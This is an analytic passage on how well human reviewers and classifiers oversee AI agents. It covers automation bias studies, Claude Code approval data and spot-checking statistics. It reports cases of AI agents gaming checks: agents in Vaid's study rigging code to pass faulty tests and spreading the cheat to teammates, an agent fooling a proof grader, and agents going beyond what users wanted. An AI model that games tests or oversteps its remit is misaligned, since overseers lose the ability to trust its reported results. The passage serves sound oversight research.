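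The time a review needs depends on the question. A reviewer can properly check whether two company registration numbers match in four seconds, but even an experienced one can't decide in that time whether a contractor should sue. An agent can therefore make short reviews more defensible by asking the reviewer a narrow question and showing the evidence beside it. To confirm a deadline, for example, it could show a March invoice and a June reminder and ask which one the deadline runs from. If the correct answer is the invoice but the agent shows only the reminder, the reviewer will quickly and confidently approve the wrong date, so the firm, not the agent, should decide what evidence the reviewer sees.

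A reviewer's authority is hard to judge from a job description. Lenders' staff in the SCHUFA case were presumably allowed to disregard a poor score, but they rarely did. A reviewer may be allowed to reject a letter but know that the manager will ask why the queue is getting longer. The firm can look at what happened after past rejections, including whether anyone overruled the reviewer and whether the reviewer had to make up the lost time.

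### What a low rejection rate means

Gulko rejected ten of 673 complaints, or 1.5%. Pressler could say the rate was low because its staff and software had prepared the complaints so well that there was little left to reject, but the rate is also consistent with a critic's view that Gulko approved almost everything that appeared on his screen.

If a reviewer never rejects good work, the rejection rate is the share of files with a mistake times the share of those mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose 1.5% of the complaints were bad and Gulko caught every one. He would have rejected ten and let no bad ones through. If instead 15% were bad, which is about 101 complaints, and he caught one in ten, he would still have rejected ten, but about 91 bad complaints would have gone to court.

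To find out which is closer to true, a firm can have a second reviewer check a random sample of the approved files against the original documents, with plenty of time and without consulting the first reviewer. Out of 100 approved complaints, the second reviewer should find no bad ones in the first case and about 14 in the second. The firm can also plant known mistakes, as with the ten letters addressed to the intake firm's own clients. This directly measures the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, which experiments have often found to be low.

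The reasons for the rejections also matter. If all ten of Gulko's rejections were for bankruptcies that the software had already flagged, the software could have made them without him. If he had rejected even one claim because it made no legal sense, he would have caught a problem that the earlier checks could not. A firm should therefore have its reviewers record the reason for each rejection and whether the agent or another program had already flagged the problem.

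Firms can also learn from what happens when somebody challenges the work. The CFPB reported that the Hanna firm dismissed over 40,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2014, and believed the firm often did so because it could not prove its claims. The CFPB and FTC cited a study in which more than 60% of collection suits ended in dismissal when the defendant appeared in court. Some of those claims may have been valid but too small to be worth a hearing. Still, a high failure rate under challenge is a warning that reviewers are letting bad cases through. Unchallenged successes are much weaker evidence of careful review. Pressler won the vast majority of its suits by default, because the people it sued did not defend themselves.

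A reviewer who is doing the job should reject more letters after an update makes the agent worse. If an independent check shows that mistakes have doubled but the reviewer still sends back 1.5% of the letters, the reviewer is probably not responding to their content. Time records can also suggest this problem, because a reviewer who spends as long on a letter about a simple unpaid invoice as on one about a disputed invoice may not be reading either letter.

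A review that changes nothing can still be meaningful, and such reviews will become more common as agents improve. A partner who reads 300 good letters and approves them all has done nothing wrong, but the firm still doesn't know whether the partner would stop a bad one. The firm should not set a target for rejections, because a reviewer who has to send back 5% of the letters can meet the target by objecting to the wording of good ones.

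## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

A partner can have the right documents, enough time and the authority to stop a letter, and still approve a bad one. The case for full review depends heavily on how often this happens. Researchers have tried to measure it by inserting mistakes into a machine's output and counting how many people notice.

### Attention, skill and misplaced trust

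Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare abnormal events and deal with them.

People are bad at monitoring for rare errors. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The intake agent's log is such a source on any day when nearly every line is correct.

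Operators also lose skill. Another blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge's observation that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring a machine "may now be an inexperienced one". Legal skills may fade in the same way. An associate who has spent three years approving the agent's deadlines without calculating any may no longer see why the June date is wrong.

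Automation bias can affect someone who is neither tired nor out of practice. Researchers first described it in aviation, where a pilot might respond to a false warning without checking the other instruments. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on the automation) from bias (adopting its advice without independent verification). They explained both by how people divide their limited attention. People give less of it to a system that is usually right, especially when they are busy. This habit is hard to break because it is sensible most of the time.

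A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but it won't restore lost skills, and a rested expert can still accept a machine's wrong output.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine is a good place to study this because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known experiments, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

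According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The AI product was imaginary, so the experiment measured trust in what the radiologists thought was AI.

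It is not settled how far experience protects people from an automated system's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without it. Each group gave only 30 ratings of such scans.

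Newer experiments use language models, which can give reasons for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If all of that loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors did about 28 points worse on those.

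The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from the AI's errors, but we can't tell whether it helped because the trial had no untrained group. The doctors were also free to ignore the AI and use their usual references.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI assistant that answers questions about skin conditions and cites its sources. The 46 physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

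The problem arose in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some of the questions in the second group may have been harder. Trusting the citations was also reasonable on average, because the assistant was right far more often when its sources seemed to support it. But a reader who finds a real source that seems to agree with the answer may stop looking, as Patron's partner did after checking six genuine citations.

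### People checking an agent's work

Someone reviewing a diagnosis knows which answer to check, but an agent produces a longer piece of work, so its reviewer has to decide what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

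In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 of those 65, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

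In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so a manager would learn little by asking them whether they were sure. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not, though fixing it also takes time.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's concern about skill, since programming skill helps people catch mistakes and those who delegate all their programming get less practice.

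These results support full review more strongly than the 39% figure alone does. In 35 cases participants ran a test or found other evidence that could reveal the defect, and they recognised the defect in 30 of those cases. The main difficulty was knowing what to test, and a firm can tell its reviewers what to test only for errors it already knows about.

Showing people more of the agent's process may not help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. A participant ordering food believed the log when it showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser had only two.

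The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but deployers shouldn't assume that an interface that speeds up review also makes it more accurate.

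### What a 97% approval rate means

Much of the available data on everyday use comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

As with Gulko's rejections, the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the commands were dangerous, so it may not be a sign of careless clicking.

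Users may also have made approval safer beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% if its access was clearly bounded. Someone whose agent can change only a disposable copy of the code has little reason to study every prompt. But one participant in the same study described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

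Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan is easier to have an opinion about than a line of code, and there are fewer plans to read. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain a mistake, though, because the user may just want the work done differently.

To see whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

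Anthropic also tested the commands on a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The 1,053 human testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only slightly, from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer protecting a real customer database would presumably pay more attention. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting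 attacks.

The classifier also did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's employees had refused some of those actions, so people do sometimes notice them. The company said at the time that the classifier was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

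### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

A user can control an agent by refusing a permission prompt or by interrupting the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

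Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users can refuse a bad action when the agent asks for approval, so they seldom need to interrupt it. Experienced users who have turned off these approval prompts let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and resembles how a partner treats a trusted associate.

However, the figures do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because users also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

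The interruption rate per turn can mislead because experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a new user's turns contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain 40. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt once every 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% would do so about once every 444. The experienced user would interrupt less than half as often per action, despite the higher rate per turn.

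There may also be a selection effect. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among the remaining users even if nobody changed their habits. Planting the same error in the sessions of new and experienced users would better test which group supervises well.

### What helps reviewers, and what it costs

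*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. It adds that this could get worse over time if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, because tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will produce more of them. The paper's evidence that people lose skill by using AI includes self-reports and early studies, so it is weaker than the evidence that people miss planted errors.

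The paper offers a long and useful list of remedies, drawn largely from research on older kinds of automation. It proposes them for agents but does not test them.

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. This should stop them from anchoring on its suggestion, but they can still change their minds afterwards. The 46 physicians who used the skin-condition assistant all answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than with conventional resources, though doctors working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

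Answering first also means doing at least part of the work. A lawyer can work out a deadline in a few minutes, but doing the same for a research note could take most of the time the agent was supposed to save. None of the agent experiments described here tested this approach.

Another option is to make people think before they can accept an output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the user at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on. These checks take time and cause some annoyance, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like systems less when they reduce over-reliance. Shi and DiFranzo add that an interruption helps only if the user engages with it rather than clicking through out of habit.

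Explanations demand less of the reviewer, but they have a poor record of preventing errors. In a small mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion made a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time, and adding explanations made no significant difference. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

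A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-specific warnings together, so it can't show which one worked. A deployer would also have to pay for the extra models, and if they shared the first model's mistake, a green light could make the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer.

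Reducing the number of alerts is probably the most popular proposal for supervising agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, sufficient for five approval requests a day but not for five hundred.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group saw only ten prompts chosen by an AI model, which included all seven unrequested actions, and blocked 53.9%. Seeing fewer prompts saved effort but did not lead people to catch more. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer alerts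 could still help someone who would otherwise get hundreds.

A third group set its own rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could allow an action, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. The comparison is imperfect because some participants may have wanted the lounge pass and Yan recruited part of this group later. Still, the result should concern supporters of advance limits, because an "ask" rule stops an unwanted action only if the person refuses it.

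Planted errors can measure a reviewer's attention and may also improve it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Participants didn't check more often, but more of them recognised the defects. Participants' confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the gain.

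Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If this pattern holds more widely, the intake firm would have to plant errors often, and someone would have to make sure no planted letter reached a client. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge performance. Anthropic's experiment used planted commands only to measure attention, so it doesn't show whether planting them regularly would keep people alert.

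These studies also did not test rotation or breaks for people reviewing agents. Both require more trained staff, and each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. Even if a break fully restored a reviewer's attention, Anthropic's figures suggest it would bring detection from about 5% back up to about 17%, which is still far too low to rely on.

Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI, because neither rotating between similar queues nor taking a break restores a lost skill. At the intake firm, associates could work out a few deadlines by hand each week before looking at the agent's dates. When the two dates differ, either the agent has made a mistake or the associate needs more training.

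## How much assurance spot-checking gives

A supervisor who spot-checks an agent reviews a sample of its work and infers the quality of the rest. The sample may give less assurance than the supervisor thinks. But spot-checking takes far less work than full review, and the experiments on reviewers make it look more attractive, since people who check everything still miss many errors.

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as answering customers and updating their records, and gets ten of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 200 random actions a day will see, on average, 2% of the errors, or one every five days. The rest go through, so spot-checking is a poor way to stop individual errors. It is better at measuring how often the agent goes wrong, which helps the company decide whether to fix it, restrict it or leave it alone.

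### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of an agent's actions are wrong and a reviewer checks n actions at random. If errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n checked actions are correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 200 checks a day and an error rate of one in 1,000, the reviewer has about an 18% chance of catching an error each day. On the other 82% of days the reviewer reports no errors, and a manager who reads those reports may conclude that the agent doesn't make any.

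The formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample. Setting the chance of a clean sample to 5% gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n random checks find no errors, then, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in 20 would be clean.

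After one clean day of 200 checks, the bound is 1.5%, which would still allow 150 wrong actions a day. To support an error rate below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 clean checks, or 15 days' worth. If the reviewer finds a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4,700 checks to make the same claim. An agent only slightly better than the target will usually fail the 3,000-check test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true error rate of about one in 28,000.

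These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. Medical researchers use the rule of three when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the company's reviewer spots 60% of the errors examined, each check has only a 0.6p chance of revealing an error. The company then needs about 5,000 clean checks, or 25 days' worth, and its chance of finding an error on any one day falls from 18% to 11%. If the reviewer caught 39%, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in the coding experiment described above, the company would need about 7,700 clean checks.

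A small firm needs almost as many checks as a large one, because the bound depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of items. The intake firm handles 40 enquiries a day, so if it checks one conflict search in ten, it will need 750 working days, or about three years, to complete 3,000 checks. A partner who has read 200 demand letters and found nothing wrong can claim only that fewer than 1.5% are bad, which could still mean three bad letters a week.

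### Errors that come together

The calculation fails if errors cluster. Suppose the company's agent makes 300 errors on one day in 30, perhaps when a monthly batch of unusual accounts arrives, and none on the other days. It still averages one error per 1,000 actions, but the company now has a 60% chance of going 15 days and 3,000 checks without finding an error, instead of the 5% chance it would have if errors were independent. On the bad day, 200 checks will almost certainly reveal the problem, but many of the 300 errors may already have taken effect.

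Errors can also cluster within a file, as in the intake example, where each step takes the earlier ones as given. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 actions by reading 20 files of ten actions each. If errors in a file always occur together, the 200 checks are worth only 20 independent ones, and the bound is 3/20, or 15%. In general, n checks are worth roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of actions checked in each file and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how strongly errors cluster within a file. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 checks are worth about 36. Checking one action from each of 200 files avoids this problem, but the reviewer then has to learn the background to 200 files instead of 20.

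Agents that can see one another's work can also spread errors. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that honest code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to rig their code to pass and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

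Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same. Some of the gap may arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on. But in a separate experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single accepted cheat raised another model's cheating from 9% to 86%.

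A supervisor who sampled an unaffected part of such a network would find a rate of about 2% and could badly underestimate the rate elsewhere. After finding a cheat, the supervisor should check the agents that could have seen it before drawing more random samples. Correcting the bad output may not be enough. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings in the team chat worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after a second warning.

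Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not carry over to customer records or legal letters. But a clean start can be misleading in other settings too. The technology site tbreak describes a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick helped the group get the remaining 34 past the grader in 27 minutes. Someone who had checked all 37 honest solutions could have claimed, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 8% of the solutions were false.

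### A new model, and the error that matters most

A model update can also change p, so the company has to restart its count of clean checks after each one. At 200 checks a day, it would probably notice a severe decline quickly. If the error rate rose to one in 100, the reviewer would have an 87% chance of finding an error on the first day. If the rate only doubled to one in 500, the chance would be 33%, and one error would not be evidence of a change, since the old model produced errors too. The company should therefore do many more checks just after an update.

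Vaid's results show how much the choice of model can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while most of the other models cheated often. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, four of 68 did. A firm that restarts its count only when the vendor announces a new model would miss such a change in instructions.

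The rule of three also counts every error equally. Suppose that, besides its ordinary mistakes, the company's agent makes a $1 million mistake once in every 100,000 actions, such as sending a large payment to the wrong account. At 10,000 actions a day, this happens about once every ten days. A random daily sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including the mistake on the day it happens, so the reviewer would see one about every 500 days. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean checks, which would take more than four years at 200 a day. No affordable sample can give assurance about errors this rare, so the company has to prevent them, for example with a cap on payments.

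### Choosing which actions to check

When checks are chosen purely at random, most fall on actions where little can go wrong. In risk-weighted sampling, the supervisor checks more of the actions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm, much as brokers concentrate their reviews on risky trades. Suppose 500 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions involve sending money or writing to outsiders, and these contain six of the day's ten errors. With 200 purely random checks, the chance of finding at least one error is 18%. If the supervisor instead takes 150 checks from this group and 50 from the rest, the chance rises to about 88%.

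But if the company has misjudged the risks, and all ten errors are among the other 9,500 actions, the chance falls to about 5%. The supervisor should therefore keep checking a random sample of the supposedly safe actions. The reviewer also can't treat the 200 checks as one sample, because a risk-weighted sample finds far more errors per check than the agent makes per action. The company has to estimate the error rate for each group separately and then combine the estimates, weighted by group size.

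Separate groups are also useful when one kind of work is uncommon. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 3,000 clean checks at a law firm included 30 injury claims, the firm could say only that the error rate on those claims is below about 10%.

In triggered sampling, an event prompts the check, such as a customer complaint, an unusually large payment, or a program finding that a deadline doesn't match the earliest unpaid invoice. Triggers direct reviewers to likely errors and can work within seconds. However, even when triggered checks find no errors, they don't show the error rate in the rest of the work, and an error that nobody anticipated may not set off any trigger. Randomly sampling the actions that triggered nothing addresses both problems.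 Lawyers have used much the same method for years to find what their software missed.

### The documents left behind

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and since 2012 courts have let lawyers use software to sort them. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first judicial opinion to approve this. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and the lawyers had about three million emails to search. Senior lawyers would label a set of emails as relevant or not, and the software would learn from their choices and score the rest.

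Both sides agreed to begin with a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate the share of relevant ones to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. For a very large collection, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401, and the collection's exact size barely changes the result. In at least seven further rounds, lawyers would check 500 or more of the software's choices and correct them. Finally, they would read another random sample of 2,399 emails from those the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important.

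MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, which it estimated would cost $200,000. Peck refused to fix the number in advance because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails would fall below that cutoff. He also declined to say how many missed emails in the final sample would be too many. He wrote that missing one highly important email might mean retraining the software, while missing several that added nothing to the case might not matter.

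Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) called it settled law that courts will allow this kind of review when the side producing the documents wants to use it. He added that courts should not hold it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. The two mining companies had agreed that each would sample the documents its software rejected, hand over any relevant ones it found, and disclose the results.

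Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those rejected, and a low figure can be misleading. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software rejects 900,000, and 5% of those turn out to be relevant. It has therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents and found only 55% of the total. Several of the article's contributors work for Relativity, which sells review software, though this example does not make such software look better.

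The intake firm has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 enquiries include ten conflicts of interest and the agent finds five. It clears the other 995 enquiries, and only five of those, or 0.5%, are wrongly cleared. A partner who checks 100 of the cleared enquiries has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, even though the agent missed half of the conflicts. The firm would learn this much earlier from the test on old enquiries with known conflicts.

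Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend that people checking a sample make their own decisions before seeing the software's. The checkers can then recheck the cases where they disagree with it, and should log every decision they change.

Generative AI has since taken over more of the work. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on July 1, 2026, LinkedIn used an AI tool to make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the tool's estimated elusion and error rates. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) report in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the judge refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production. DISCO, a legal software vendor, contrasts this with *FTC v. Uber*, in which a judge in the same district ruled a day later, after a specific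 challenge to the tool's results, that the producing side had to hand over a sample of documents marked as irrelevant.

The *Schulte* approach spares companies expensive arguments about method, but it denies the other side figures that might be the best evidence of a deficiency. Because LinkedIn's sampling results were not disclosed, the case also doesn't show how good a sample has to be. DLA Piper (2026) still regards measures such as elusion as important to a defensible review, even if the other side can't demand them.

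### Sixty items without a mistake

Auditors of US public companies rely on samples under rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor tests whether a company's staff follow a control, such as getting approval for payments, and can tolerate failures in 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is above 5%. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. If there are two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high.

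A law firm would not tolerate sending 5% of its demand letters to its own clients. Auditors can accept a rate like this partly because a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper and they combine the sample with other tests. The PCAOB warns that levels of risk used in other fields are not necessarily relevant to auditing. Levels used in auditing may not suit other fields either, so a deployer shouldn't choose 60 checks just because auditors do.

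The more useful lessons are about when not to sample. The PCAOB requires auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. It also points out that auditors cannot find missing entries by sampling recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor might start from the shipping documents. The intake firm could likewise start from its list of existing clients and their former names, and check whether any appear as the other side in recent enquiries.

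Auditors must consider the cause of each error as well as the number of errors. Under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than discovering a mistake. A supervisor who finds that an agent has rigged a test should likewise widen the inquiry, even if the sample's error rate is within the tolerated limit.

### Why one false citation is too many

Courts tolerate more error in a search for documents than in a citation. They accept samples from lawyers who may have missed thousands of relevant emails, but punish lawyers for citing a single invented case. Lawyers answering a demand for documents must make a reasonable search in proportion to the case. Peck wrote that no lawyer searching more than three million emails could honestly certify that the result was complete. At MSL's estimate of $5 per document, reading all the emails would have cost about $15 million,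 and the readers would still have missed some relevant ones.

No false citations are acceptable, and checking a sample can't show that every citation is real. The brief described earlier contained one false citation out of 58. A lawyer who checked ten at random would have had only a 17% chance of picking the false one. At five minutes each, checking all 58 would have taken less than five hours. The lawyer also chose those 58 cases and put them before a judge who might rely on any of them, whereas nobody chose what three million emails would contain.

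Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) makes a similar distinction. It requires a lawyer to certify that the initial disclosures, which list the evidence a party may use to support its own case, are complete and correct, but it does not require a lawyer to certify that the documents produced at the other side's request are complete. Peck relied on this difference when the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* objected to his ruling.

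Courts may be more forgiving of missed documents than of false citations partly because they seldom see the harm that missed documents cause. False citations are easy to discover, but the other side may never learn that the software rejected an important email. Even so, sampling the rejected documents is better than the older practice of trusting the search. Peck cites a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found only about 20%.

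Under the plan in *Da Silva Moore*, lawyers would rely on a sample to check the emails the software rejected, but they would read the ones it selected before handing them over.

### When a sample is enough

Spot-checking alone can be adequate if a single error does little harm and someone can correct it later. The agent also has to do enough similar work to fill a sample, and its model, instructions and caseload have to stay much the same while the sample builds up. Sorting incoming emails by subject is a good example. If the company can tolerate 1% of emails going to the wrong department, it needs about 300 random checks that find no errors after each update, or 500 if its reviewer spots 60% of the errors. Staff who receive the wrong email will forward it, and their complaints give the company another measure of the error rate.

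Spot-checking doesn't suit the intake firm's demand letters, because a correction would come too late. Deadlines seem more suitable, but a lawyer who checks one in ten leaves any errors in the other nine uncorrected. The firm could run its deadline-checking program on every file and then check a random sample of the deadlines the program accepts. The sample would show how well the program works, but the program itself would protect each client.

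## What happens when agents outpace their reviewers

Checking, sampling and monitoring all take human time, and there may not be enough of it. An agent may take more actions in a day than its reviewers can examine, or a single action may do irreversible harm before anyone can respond. Hiring more reviewers helps with the problem of volume but not the problem of speed, since a deletion can take only nine seconds.

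### More actions than hours

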